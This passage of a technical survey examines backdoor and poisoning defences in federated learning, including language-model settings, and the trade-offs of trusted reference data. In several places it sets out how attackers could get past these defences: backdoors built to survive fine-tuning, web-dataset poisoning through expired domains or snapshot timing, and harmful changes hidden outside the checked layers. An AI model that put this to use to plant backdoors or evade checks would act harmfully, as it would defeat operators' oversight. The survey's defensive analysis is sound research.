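Accuracy and protection both improved quickly as Fenaux and colleagues added clean examples, but using more than 4% of the training data brought almost no further benefit. That 4% is 20 times the 100 images that FLTrust used on the same dataset. The server also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning without knowing whether a backdoor remains. Fenaux and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the clean data and chose the point with the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs. In all 12 cases they examined, the backdoor worked less than half the time at that point.

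Fenaux and colleagues aimed their attacks at the defence that runs before fine-tuning. They argue that the best attack on that defence is also the best attack on the defence combined with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that will pass. But two backdoors with the same deviation could differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker could train specifically for survival. The combined defences therefore haven't been tested against an attacker who prepares for both stages.

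Fine-tuning works under secure aggregation because it needs only the combined model, whereas FLTrust, Krum and FLAME have to read individual updates. A server that sees only the sum can still require clients to prove that their updates are within a fixed norm bound, and then fine-tune the combined model. In these tests, that combination raised the number of malicious clients needed for a successful attack from one to four out of 20.

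## What does the clean-data assumption cost in deployment?

For some tasks, a reference set of 100 examples is easy to collect. It is harder to make the examples resemble the clients' data, keep attackers away from them and replace them as the data changes. Researchers have tested how closely the examples must match the clients' data, but have done much less work on the other two problems.

### Size and balance

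Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on unevenly distributed handwritten digits, using reference sets of 50 to 500 images. With 100 images, the error under attack was already close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and larger sets helped only slightly. They drew the reference images at random from the clients' data. A real server can't do this without pooling that data, which federated learning is designed to avoid.

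Whether 100 examples are enough for another task depends partly on how many categories it has and how rare they are. With ten equally common categories, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.03% chance of missing at least one. But if a category makes up 1% of the data, the same size sample has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 examples.

Cao and colleagues also tested unbalanced reference sets, in which one category was overrepresented. The last column of the table shows the error rate without any attack when one category made up 80% of the set. The other columns show error rates when 20% of clients were malicious and used an attack tuned to FLTrust.

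| Task | Balanced set | One category 40% | One category 60% | One category 80% | 80%, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, uneven | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 5% | 6% | 9% | 48% | 7% |
| Cancer tissue images | 13% | 14% | 89% | 89% | 13% |

When one category made up 80% of the reference data, training on CIFAR-10 failed even with no attacker. On the other tasks, the same imbalance barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, but it removed the protection against malicious updates. On cancer tissue images, with one category at 60% of the reference data, the error was 13% without an attack and 89% with one. On these tasks, an operator who checked accuracy only without an attack would not notice that the reference set was inadequate.

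The tuned attack was not always the most damaging. On evenly distributed digits with one category at 60%, it raised the error to only 12%, while an older attack designed for Krum raised it to 89%. The table may therefore understate the danger of moderate imbalance.

Chance would almost never produce such imbalance. In a random sample of 100 from ten equal categories, each category's share typically varies by about three percentage points. A share of 40% would come from how someone collected the data, for example by using whatever images were easiest to get. The experiment also varied only the mix of categories. A reference set with the right mix can still differ from the clients' data in other ways, such as the camera, microscope or writing style.

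### Which honest clients lose influence

A simplified calculation shows how an imbalanced reference set shifts influence between clients under FLTrust. Suppose there are ten categories of data, each pushing the model at a right angle to the others, and an update is the sum of these pushes weighted by each category's share of the data. Half of each client's data comes from one category and the rest is spread evenly, roughly as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. For one tenth of the honest clients, that main category is the one over-represented in the reference set.

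| Share of that category in the reference set | Score of its specialists | Score of other honest clients | Specialists' share of the honest weight | Weight of 20% malicious clients with a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 23% | 26% |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 32% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.15 | 41% | 39% |

As the set becomes less balanced, most honest clients lose influence to the specialists and to any attacker who can imitate the server's direction. Real updates don't separate so neatly by category, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. The figures also don't explain why training on CIFAR-10 collapsed without an attacker.

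Honest clients with unusual enough data can lose influence even when the reference set is balanced. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) measures how many honest updates a defence of this kind keeps. The server applied each update to the current model and measured the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out digits. Ten of 50 clients took part in each round, and 20% of all clients trained on false labels.

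An honest update based on unusual data can lower accuracy when applied alone, so Shrestha and Joshi used an adaptive threshold instead of rejecting every update that lowered accuracy. The server compared each update's change in accuracy with the round's median and rejected the update only if its change was more than 3.5 deviations below that median. A second test compared the update's direction and norm with those of the other updates.

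| | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates kept | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Final accuracy | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Final accuracy with trust weights and no rejection | 98.4% | 96.4% |

On very uneven data, the server discarded nearly a quarter of honest updates, but its model was still far more accurate than plain averaging, which reached 79.6%. Weighting updates by trust without rejecting any gave about one point higher accuracy, but this gap is smaller than the typical variation between the five runs.

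Shrestha and Joshi report only totals, so their results don't show whether the server repeatedly rejected the same few clients, which would do more harm than scattered rejections. The figures also combine the two tests, so the reference data may have caused only some of the losses. The figures are consistent with what *FedGuard* (2025) claims, that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when data differs strongly between clients.

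Defences without reference data tend to favour the larger group of honest clients, as *BOBA* (2022) also found. Defences with reference data instead favour clients who resemble the server's examples. This could help a minority if the operator deliberately includes examples of the minority's data. But the operator has to know that the minority exists, which is difficult when the clients' data is private.

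### Very small sets and missing categories

Some defences need even fewer examples than FLTrust. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one image per category in *FedGraM*. They argue that privacy concerns make it impractical to keep a large dataset on the server, and that accuracy on a small one is too coarse a measure. On ten images, for example, accuracy can change only in steps of ten percentage points.

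*FedGraM* instead measures how well each client's model separates the categories. The server feeds its images through all but the final layers of the model, which turns each image into a vector. It scales these vectors to length 1 and puts the cosine similarity of every pair into a table called a Gram matrix. With ten categories, the norm of this matrix is about 3.2 if the vectors are at right angles to each other and 10 if they are identical. A high norm means the model separates the categories poorly, so the server discards the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

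Wu and colleagues tested this with 500 clients, selecting 50 per round. On CIFAR-10 with 15% of clients malicious, the model reached 72.6% accuracy under the stealthy attack from *A Little Is Enough*, compared with 48.8% for the trimmed mean. These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and an operator might not be able to tell when that point occurs.

The method worked less well when the server had examples of only some categories. It still resisted certain attacks, but on all three datasets it failed against one that keeps malicious updates close to the honest ones. This is partly because the server compares categories in pairs, and missing categories leave it fewer pairs to compare. Ten categories give 45 pairs, five give ten, and three give three. A malicious model can confuse the missing categories without affecting the server's measurement. Wu and colleagues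 therefore advise operators to collect examples of every category if they can.

Even with a complete reference set, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *FedGraM* fell to 22.0% when malicious clients trained their models to spread all images apart, regardless of category. Applying the trimmed mean after *FedGraM* restored accuracy to 72.3%, because the malicious models were by then easier to recognise as outliers.

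*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses two clean examples per category, or 20 for handwritten digits. Its method measures the direction of updates, as FLTrust does, but relies on two further conditions.

The first is that every client adds so much random noise to its update, for privacy, that the noise dominates. The distribution of this noise is known, so the server can reject any update with the wrong norm or an unusual distribution of values. In a model with 100,000 parameters, the permitted norms lie within about 0.7% of the expected value, which leaves little room for anything harmful. Xiang and colleagues say the reference data would not be enough without this test, because the server will sometimes select a malicious update by chance.

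The second condition is that the server must estimate how many clients are honest. It adds up each client's scores over the rounds and keeps that many clients, choosing those with the highest totals. When half the clients were honest but the server assumed 80% were, accuracy on one digit dataset fell from 64% to 54% at the strictest privacy setting, but only from 87% to 85% at the loosest.

Under these conditions, the method withstood attacks by up to 90% of clients with little loss of accuracy, except at the strictest privacy settings. Xiang and colleagues did not test backdoors. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know the server's examples, which limits where an operator can get them.

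### Public data may not be clean

An operator can download public data instead of having someone create it, but an attacker may have been able to change it first. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to make such changes.

- Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired. An attacker can buy such a domain and serve a different image from the one that the dataset's creators saw.
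- Other datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia. The official snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a harmful edit just before it reaches a particular article. Even if an editor soon reverses the change, the snapshot keeps it.

These attacks target large training datasets, not the reference sets used in federated learning. A small random sample would often contain no poisoned examples. If 0.01% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples would include a poisoned one only about 1% of the time. People can also inspect 100 examples by hand, although they may overlook a faint pattern in an image. The risk is greater if the attacker can guess which part of a public dataset the operator will use.

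Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its reference set is poisoned, whether through data taken from the internet or tampering by an insider. Suppose the server's update should point in the direction (1, 0), like those of eight honest clients. Two malicious clients send (0.6, 0.8), where the second number is the harmful part. With clean reference data, the honest clients each score 1 and the malicious clients 0.6, so the malicious clients get 13% of the total weight. If poisoned examples turn the server's update to (0.8, 0.6), the honest clients each score 0.8 and the malicious clients 0.96. The malicious clients then get 23% of the total weight, and each has more weight than any honest client.

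A poisoned set can do more direct harm when the server uses it to repair the model. Fine-tuning on examples that contain the attacker's pattern could train the backdoor into the model instead of removing it.

Clean data can also be unsuitable. A carefully checked collection of encyclopaedia articles contains no malicious examples, but it is a poor guide to how people write text messages. An honest client's update could then look suspicious only because the client's data is closer to real use.

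### Where the examples could come from

Cao and colleagues suggest that a company ask its employees to generate and label the reference data. They report that Google had employees type with its Gboard keyboard to create a reference set for next-word prediction. Staff data is easier to protect from outsiders, though not from a malicious employee. It may also be unrepresentative, since a technology company's staff probably don't type like the general public.

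Paid labelling suits tasks that most people can do, such as reading digits. At one minute per image, labelling 100 images takes less than two hours, and labelling the 2,000 that Fenaux and colleagues used for fine-tuning takes about 33 hours. Next-word prediction needs no labels because the text itself supplies the next word. Medical images usually need a specialist to label them. Cao and colleagues describe the cost of a set of about 100 examples as small but give no figure. Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025), by contrast, say in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* that such data is difficult to obtain in large distributed systems, but they don't elaborate.

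Volunteers among the users could supply more realistic data, but attackers can volunteer too. If 0.1% of volunteers are malicious and 100 of them each provide one example, there is a 10% chance that at least one example comes from an attacker. At 1%, the chance is 63%. One bad example in 100 might do little harm, but the experiments on FLTrust don't show how many bad examples the method can tolerate. Volunteers may also differ from users who prefer to keep their data private.

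Wu and colleagues propose getting the examples from within the federation. One participant could act as the server and collect them, or all clients could contribute to a shared public set. The first option gives one participant's data a special role in judging everyone else's. The second would represent more clients, but it would also let attackers contribute examples and see the whole set. Defences that depend on secrecy, such as Xiang and colleagues', could not use a public set.

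### A medical example

An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows what a group of hospitals might gain from reference data. They took 4,000 training images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, set 100 aside for the server, and divided the rest among 40 simulated clients. When eight clients were malicious and used the attack tuned to FLTrust, FLTrust had an error of 13%, compared with 50% for the trimmed mean and 47% for the median.

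The server held 100 images, about as many as the average client. In a real federation, someone would have to obtain these images from patients or an archive, and a pathologist would have to check the labels. The project would then have a central collection of medical images, which federated learning is partly meant to avoid.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category, which an organisation may process only under specific exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent or certain kinds of scientific research. Patients can withdraw their consent at any time, so an operator that relies on consent needs a way to remove their images from the reference set. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, but removing the name from a medical record is often not enough to make it anonymous.

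These rules apply even to a set of 100 images. With a set that small, the hospitals have fewer patients to ask and fewer records to protect, but they still need a legal basis for sharing the images.

The easiest solution would be to use images from one hospital that already has permission. But its patients and equipment may differ from those elsewhere, and an unbalanced set can make attacks more damaging. FLTrust's error under attack rose to 89% when one tissue type made up 60% of the reference set. Taking three images from each of the 40 hospitals would probably give a more representative set of 120. One compromised hospital would then control only 2.5% of the set, but all 40 would have to agree to share patient data.

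### One set per task, kept up to date

A company that trains several models needs reference data for each. Xu and colleagues describe keyboard models for 12 combinations of language and region, including separate ones for Spanish in Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Twelve reference sets of 100 examples each would contain only 1,200 examples, but finding suitable people in every region to write or check the examples would probably take more effort than storing or processing them.

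The operator would also need to replace the sets as people's language changes. If a new expression becomes popular after the data is collected, honest clients will train on it, and their updates will gain a component that the server's update lacks. If this component is as long as the rest of the update and at a right angle to it, an update that used to score 1 under FLTrust will score 0.71. A new category has the same effect as one that was missing from the start.

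Cao et al., Wu et al. and Xiang et al. all used fixed datasets, so their experiments don't show how quickly a reference set becomes outdated. A company that renewed 12 sets every three months would have to collect and check 48 sets a year. It could renew them less often for tasks that change slowly, such as recognising digits.

The extra computation depends on how the server uses the reference data. Cao and colleagues call the extra work for FLTrust's server negligible, and clients do no extra work. Testing every update on the reference data takes far more computation. With 1,000 reference examples, a server that applied Shrestha and Joshi's accuracy test to the 6,500 devices in a round of keyboard-model training would make 6.5 million predictions per round.

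Both approaches also require the server to read individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. At four bytes per number, updates from 6,500 devices would total about 62 GB per round for the smallest keyboard model.

### Public text in Google's keyboard

Public data can also be used for pretraining. Xu and colleagues first trained each of Google's keyboard models on text from public web pages and then continued with federated learning on users' devices. For the British English next-word model, this reduced federated training by about 1,000 rounds, or about 6.5 million contributions from phones at 6,500 devices per round. The benefit diminished with more web text, and they used only half of the dataset.

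Web text differs from what people type on their phones, but the difference matters less in pretraining because federated training can correct the model afterwards. If the server used the same text to judge updates, the mismatch could reduce the influence of honest clients in every round. The success of pretraining therefore doesn't show that web text would make good reference data.

Pretraining can still expose a model to poisoned examples, and a large part of a web dataset is much more likely to contain them than the 100 examples a server draws from it. Later training on users' data might not remove a backdoor on rare inputs, since few clients would have data that contradicts it.

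Xu and colleagues also used public posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, to choose how much privacy noise to add before training on real users' data. A defender could similarly use public data to make a first estimate of a norm bound. The estimate would need checking in the real deployment, but the server would not use public data to decide which clients to trust.

### Why not train on the clean data alone?

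A server with clean data for the task could avoid malicious clients by training on that data alone. In Cao and colleagues' digit experiment, training only on the server's 100 clean images gave an error rate of 21%, while FLTrust, using the same images, had 5% with no attack. FLTrust's error was still only 6% when a fifth of the clients were malicious and used an attack tuned to it.

The advantage of federated learning shrinks as the reference set grows. Fenaux and colleagues limit their clean data to 1–4% of all training data, because with much more the server could train a good model by itself. They also keep it smaller than the average client's dataset, but in their experiments with 20 clients that still allows a fairly large set. A model trained only on their 2,000 CIFAR-10 images would compete better with the federated model than one trained on 100. The comparison on digits doesn't show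 how much the clients would add on other tasks or with larger reference sets.

An operator can make this comparison for its own task. Malicious clients can't affect a model that the server trains only on the reference data, so that model's accuracy is a useful minimum. If the federated model does worse on trusted test data, the operator can use the server's model instead. This check would catch a collapse in accuracy, such as the 90% error rates with unbalanced sets, but not a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

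Google's experience also suggests that federated learning can still be necessary when public data is available. Google pretrained its keyboard models on web text, then trained them for 430 to 3,600 rounds on users' devices.

Clients are most valuable when they have data the server lacks, such as a regional expression or a rare type of tissue. But a defence that compares updates with the server's data tends to give these clients less weight. A broader reference set makes the defence fairer to them, but it is harder to collect and leaves less for the clients to add.

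## Can a defence do without clean reference data?

Clean reference data lets a server choose between two groups of updates that otherwise look equally plausible. A defence without it needs another reason to prefer one group. Researchers have tried clean data held by another organisation, synthetic data, each client's past behaviour, and estimates built from the clients' own updates. Some of these defences still use information that the clients did not supply, such as another organisation's data, a few real records, or images unrelated to the task. Defences that rely only on what the clients send have to assume either that most clients are honest or that malicious clients behave in detectable ways.

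### An outside auditor

In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a separate organisation holds the clean data and audits the updates for the server. FL-OA builds on FL-Auditor, an earlier system with the same division of roles.

1. The server sends the current model to the selected clients and to the auditor.
2. The clients train on their own data, and the auditor trains on its reference data.
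3. The server forwards every client's update to the auditor.
4. The auditor scores each update by its cosine similarity with the auditor's own update and counts negative values as 0, as in FLTrust. It compares only 30% of the parameters, choosing those where the client's values are large and unlike other clients' values.
5. The auditor rescales the updates to the norm of its own and returns them with the scores. The server averages them, weighted by score.

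FL-OA also changes how honest clients train, so that their updates differ less. It adds a step that steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, and it corrects for each client's past drift from the shared model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20 per round, for 500 rounds. Half the clients were malicious and either sent random noise or reversed the signs of half the numbers in their updates. The table shows accuracy on very uneven CIFAR-10 data. FLgym is a recent defence that restores weight to clients it has filtered out by mistake.

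| Defence | No attack | Noise | Reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 74% | 34% | 60% |
| FL-Auditor | 74% | 34% | 62% |
| FLgym | 79% | 63% | 61% |
| FL-OA | 79% | 63% | 68% |

FLTrust's result under noise is puzzling, because the method should have given the noise almost no weight. Each update held more than ten million numbers, and zero-centred noise of that length typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.0003 with any fixed update. The paper attributes the result to the mismatch between the reference data and the clients' data, but FLTrust also lost 32 points when all the data came from one distribution. Its implementation may explain part of the gap.

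Much of FL-OA's advantage came from the changes to training. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, split very unevenly among clients, FL-OA reached 39.4% accuracy when half the clients sent noise. Without the training changes, accuracy fell to 29.3%. Comparing all the parameters instead of 30% of them lowered it only to 35.6%.

FL-OA kept working when most clients were malicious. With 70% of clients reversing signs in their updates, it reached 61.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 data split very unevenly among clients, compared with 15.7% for plain averaging. It can do this because it relies on the auditor's data instead of an honest majority to decide which updates to trust. But none of the attacks was designed to evade FL-OA. Reversing half the signs at random turns an update to roughly a right angle from its original direction, which a test of direction can easily detect.

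The auditor's data must still resemble the clients'. When each client held only two categories, accuracy stayed below 60% even without an attack. With 30% of clients sending noise, accuracy was about 26% when the auditor also held two categories and 47% when it held all ten.

#### What the auditor costs

The server no longer has to collect clean data, but another organisation does. That organisation also sees every client's update, which an attacker could use to reconstruct private data, so clients have to trust two organisations with their privacy instead of one.

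Forwarding the updates takes time. Each was 41.8 MB, so 20 of them came to 836 MB per round. A round took 7.5 minutes with FL-OA and 4.1 minutes with FLTrust, a difference that adds up to about 29 hours over 500 rounds.

The method fails if the auditor colludes with malicious clients. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest using several auditors and averaging their scores, but one dishonest auditor can heavily skew an average. Suppose two honest auditors score every honest client 0.4 and every malicious client 0, while a dishonest third gives honest clients 0 and malicious ones 1. The average is 0.27 for honest clients and 0.33 for malicious ones. The median would be 0.4 for honest clients and 0 for malicious ones, so it would be safer as long as most auditors are honest.

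A participating client with trusted data could do the auditor's job, which would avoid bringing in a new organisation. But the operator would need a reason to trust that client in particular.

### Synthetic reference data

Some methods use synthetic data to enlarge a small real sample. In *GuardFed* (2025), the server starts with a few real records and fits a statistical model of how the values in each column vary and depend on one another. It then draws new records from the model and uses them to judge clients. These synthetic records can't represent kinds of client missing from the original ones. If the original records are poisoned, the synthetic ones will probably reproduce the problem.

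*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, a defence that needs no real reference data. It instead generates synthetic examples from how the shared model changes during training.

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages only the largest group, and saves the resulting global model.
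2. It creates 100 artificial examples with arbitrary starting values.
3. It picks a saved model at random, trains a copy on the artificial examples for 15 steps, and measures the distance to the model saved 15 rounds later.
4. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce this distance, and repeats steps 3 and 4 at least 5,000 times.
5. In every later round, it measures each client's loss on the finished examples.

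The examples only need to move the model in roughly the way the clients' data did, so that a malicious model has an unusual loss on them. They don't need to look like real data. One version of SafeFL rejects every client whose loss is above the median, and the other groups the losses and keeps the clients in the largest group.

Dou and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets, with 30% of clients attacking in every round. The table shows the share of clients that each defence classified correctly on CIFAR-10. A defence that never flagged a client would score 70% under attack. In the distributed backdoor, each malicious client plants part of the attacker's pattern.

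| Defence | No attack | Untargeted attack | Enlarged backdoor updates | Distributed backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 57% | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| FLDetector | 65% | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| FLTrust | 82% | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| SafeFL, median | 94% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| SafeFL, grouping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the median version can't be right if the method works as described. A rule that rejects half the clients can classify only about half of them correctly when all are honest. If 30 of every 100 clients are malicious, it must reject at least 20 honest ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. This casts some doubt on the other results too. Classification accuracy is also a poor measure of FLTrust, which mainly reduces the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them.

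The synthetic examples contain only information that came from the clients. If malicious clients form the largest group in the early rounds, the server will build examples that favour them. This could happen even when most clients are honest. For example, if 70 honest clients with uneven data split into three groups of 23 or 24, then 30 malicious clients that send nearly identical models would form the largest group.

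Dou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see every client's model and knew the aggregation rule, and they included an attack they call adaptive. A more specific attack is also possible, because malicious clients receive the global model in each early round and could run the same procedure to build a similar set of examples. They could then check in advance whether a harmful model would have an ordinary loss.

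*FedFG* (2026) builds its test inputs with generators supplied by the clients. The server combines these into one generator, which turns random noise and a chosen category into artificial features, the internal values a classifier uses to make its decision. The server feeds these features to every client's classifier and looks for outliers using the median and the median absolute deviation. Malicious clients can influence both the generator and the statistics, so this method also depends on honest clients dominating.

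#### Inputs unrelated to the task

BackdoorIndicator uses real inputs from outside the task, such as images that belong to none of the model's categories. The server trains the global model to give a chosen answer on these inputs before sending it out. Ordinary training tends to erase this learned answer, while training a backdoor tends to preserve it, so the server flags clients as suspicious if their models still give it.

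Unrelated images are much easier to obtain than examples that match private data. In the same CIFAR-10 tests by Dou and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator classified 95% of clients correctly without an attack, 94% with enlarged backdoor updates and 100% with the distributed backdoor. The method does not depend on the size of the honest group as a median does, but it does need backdoor training to leave this particular trace, which an attacker who knows about the marker might learn to remove.

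### Each client's own history

A server can also compare a client's updates with its earlier ones. FLDetector, a 2022 method, predicts each client's next update and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) describes how the server estimates the curvature of the loss from recent changes in the global model and in the updates. The curvature determines how an honest update should change as the model changes.

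Suppose a client's last update was 0.6 and the model has since moved by 1. If the estimated curvature implies that updates shrink by 0.2 per unit of movement, the server expects an update of 0.4. The prediction error is 0.05 if the client sends 0.45 and 1 if it sends −0.6. With many parameters, the error is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual updates.

The server averages these errors over a window of recent rounds to get a suspicion score for each client. *FedSECA* (2024), which reproduced the method for comparison, used ten rounds. The server then runs a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with the higher scores.

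The predictions may be rough, because FLDetector uses the same curvature estimate for every client even when their data differs. *FedRecover* (2022) tried using a shared estimate to repair a model after an attack, and found that the repaired model could be little better than guessing. Detection doesn't need such accurate predictions, since it only has to rank clients. But in the comparison by Dou and colleagues, FLDetector flagged 35% of clients when none was malicious. When some attackers enlarged their updates and others planted the distributed backdoor, it classified only 69% of clients correctly, slightly fewer than if it had flagged nobody.

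A client's long record of consistent updates does not prove that it is honest, because malicious clients can be just as consistent. They also have a reason to be, since the effects of repeated updates in one direction add up.

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) also uses past updates, and tries to separate malicious clients from honest ones with poor-quality data. It reports losing about 1% of accuracy with up to 47.5% of clients malicious. *FedUP* (2025) states that detection methods fail once malicious clients are the majority, although FL-OA's results suggest an exception for methods with outside data.

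#### Losses that clients report themselves

Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, don't examine updates at all. Each client reports its average training loss, and the server calculates the relative change from the previous round:

Δ = |new loss − old loss| / (old loss + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if Δ is above an upper threshold. It also flags a client if Δ is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, since this may mean that the client isn't really training. Both thresholds are static.

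Suppose the server flags any client whose loss changes by more than 50% or less than 1%. A client whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 passes, because that is a change of 10%. The server flags a client whose loss jumps from 2.0 to 4.0, a change of 100%, or stays at 2.0. It gives a flagged client less weight for a set number of rounds, which stops an attacker from regaining full influence by behaving well for one round.

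Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits for 20 rounds, with five clients holding uneven data. One client was malicious and reported false losses. Final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The paper does not give the threshold values or compare the method with any other defence.

Plain averaging ignores the reported losses, so false reports alone could not have reduced its accuracy to 41% in this experiment. Either the malicious client also sent harmful updates or something else disrupted training, but the paper doesn't explain what caused the drop.

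This method needs no honest majority, because the server judges each client separately. But it assumes that a malicious client's reported loss will look strange. An attacker who knows the rule can send any update it likes and report plausible losses, such as 2.0, 1.8 and 1.62. The server can't check these numbers without data of its own. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

### An estimate from all the clients

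In *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, Ebron, Zhang and Yang try to estimate the correct update without deciding which clients are malicious. Their method, FedTruth, borrows from research on combining conflicting reports from sources of unknown reliability.

The server starts with the average of all updates. It gives more weight to updates close to this estimate, calculates a new weighted average, and repeats until the result settles, usually after 5–40 repetitions. Suppose three clients send 2, 3 and 10. The average is 5, and the updates are 3, 2 and 5 away from it. If each update's weight is proportional to one divided by its distance from the current estimate, the next two estimates are 4.03 and 3.42. The estimates continue towards 3, the median.

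With these weights and Euclidean distance, FedTruth follows a standard procedure for finding the geometric median of the updates. Another version uses logarithmic weights, which reduce the influence of distant updates less sharply.

Ebron and colleagues offer a proof that, if fewer than half the clients selected in each round are malicious, FedTruth's error never exceeds the largest distance between two honest updates. But one step replaces the distance from honest updates to any update with the distance between honest updates alone, which is invalid because malicious updates can be much further away. The proof also uses no property of FedTruth's weights except that they add up to 1, so it would equally prove that a plain average is safe, which is false.

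Ebron and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with ten clients per round, each holding mostly images of one digit. When three clients multiplied their updates by ten, FedTruth was unaffected. With four, it learned more slowly but still reached 80% accuracy after 100 rounds, while FLTrust, Krum and FLAME were unaffected. When 95% of each client's data came from one digit, FedTruth was less accurate even with three attackers, though only FLTrust did better.

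FedTruth also did well against backdoors with three malicious clients per round. A backdoor using unusual digits from old Swedish records succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with about 20% under FLTrust and more than 40% under the median and trimmed mean. FedTruth took 4.9 seconds to combine updates from 1,000 clients, compared with 3.5 for FLTrust and 825 for FLAME.

The operator has to choose a distance measure, and the best one depends on the attack. Euclidean distance worked well against enlarged updates, which cosine distance cannot detect. Measures of direction removed the distributed backdoor fastest. When direction and Euclidean distance were combined in equal parts, the model failed to learn the main task in the backdoor test.

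Ebron and colleagues argue that FedTruth is hard to evade because its estimate keeps changing during the calculation. They did not test this in the paper, and the argument is weak if an attacker can estimate the honest updates and run the same calculation in advance. The experiments also fixed the number of malicious clients in each round, so they don't cover rounds where most of the clients are malicious by chance.

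### A small part of a language model

*FedLNS* reduces the risk from unlucky rounds by comparing current clients with a record of earlier ones. It is designed for language models and examines only their normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. These layers contain very few of the model's parameters, but training on corrupted text tends to change them in unusual ways.

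1. The server records how each client changed the normalisation parameters, and keeps the latest record for every client it has seen.
2. Once it has records from 100 of the 200 clients, it calculates the median and the median absolute deviation for each of these parameters.
3. It expresses each current client's changes as numbers of deviations from the median, and takes the median size of these numbers as the client's score.
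4. It tests whether the current clients are better described as one group or two. If there are two, it keeps the group with the lower typical score.
5. It averages the complete updates of the clients it has kept.

The experiments used 20 clients per round and up to 40% malicious clients overall. At 40%, malicious clients make up at least half of the selected clients in nearly a quarter of rounds. But if the server has records from 100 randomly selected clients, the chance that at least half of the records are malicious is about 0.3%. The reference can therefore remain sound even when the current round has a malicious majority.

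The malicious clients replaced every word or word fragment the model was supposed to predict with a random one. The table shows perplexity on uneven data when 40% of clients are malicious. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the correct text, and lower is better.

| Model and training text | Best other defence | *FedLNS* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, Wikipedia | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | 732 | 658 |
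| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | 233 | 220 |

*FedLNS* did best on all three tasks, even though the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were given the true malicious share and it was not. On evenly distributed Wikipedia data, the perplexity of *FedLNS* rose by 2.8% as the malicious share increased from 0% to 40%, compared with 15% for FLAME and 28% for plain averaging.

These models were weak and trained from scratch. A perplexity of 1,287 means a model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,287 equally likely options. The results may therefore not carry over to fine-tuning capable language models. The researchers also reported each model at its best point on test data, which an operator might not be able to identify.

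*FedLNS* assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that attackers cannot create fake identities. It also excludes attackers who deliberately imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers. This exclusion matters because the server checks only those layers but averages the whole update. In the smallest version of GPT-2, they contain about 38,000 of the 124 million parameters. An attacker could train the normalisation layers on ordinary text and put the harmful changes in the rest of the model.
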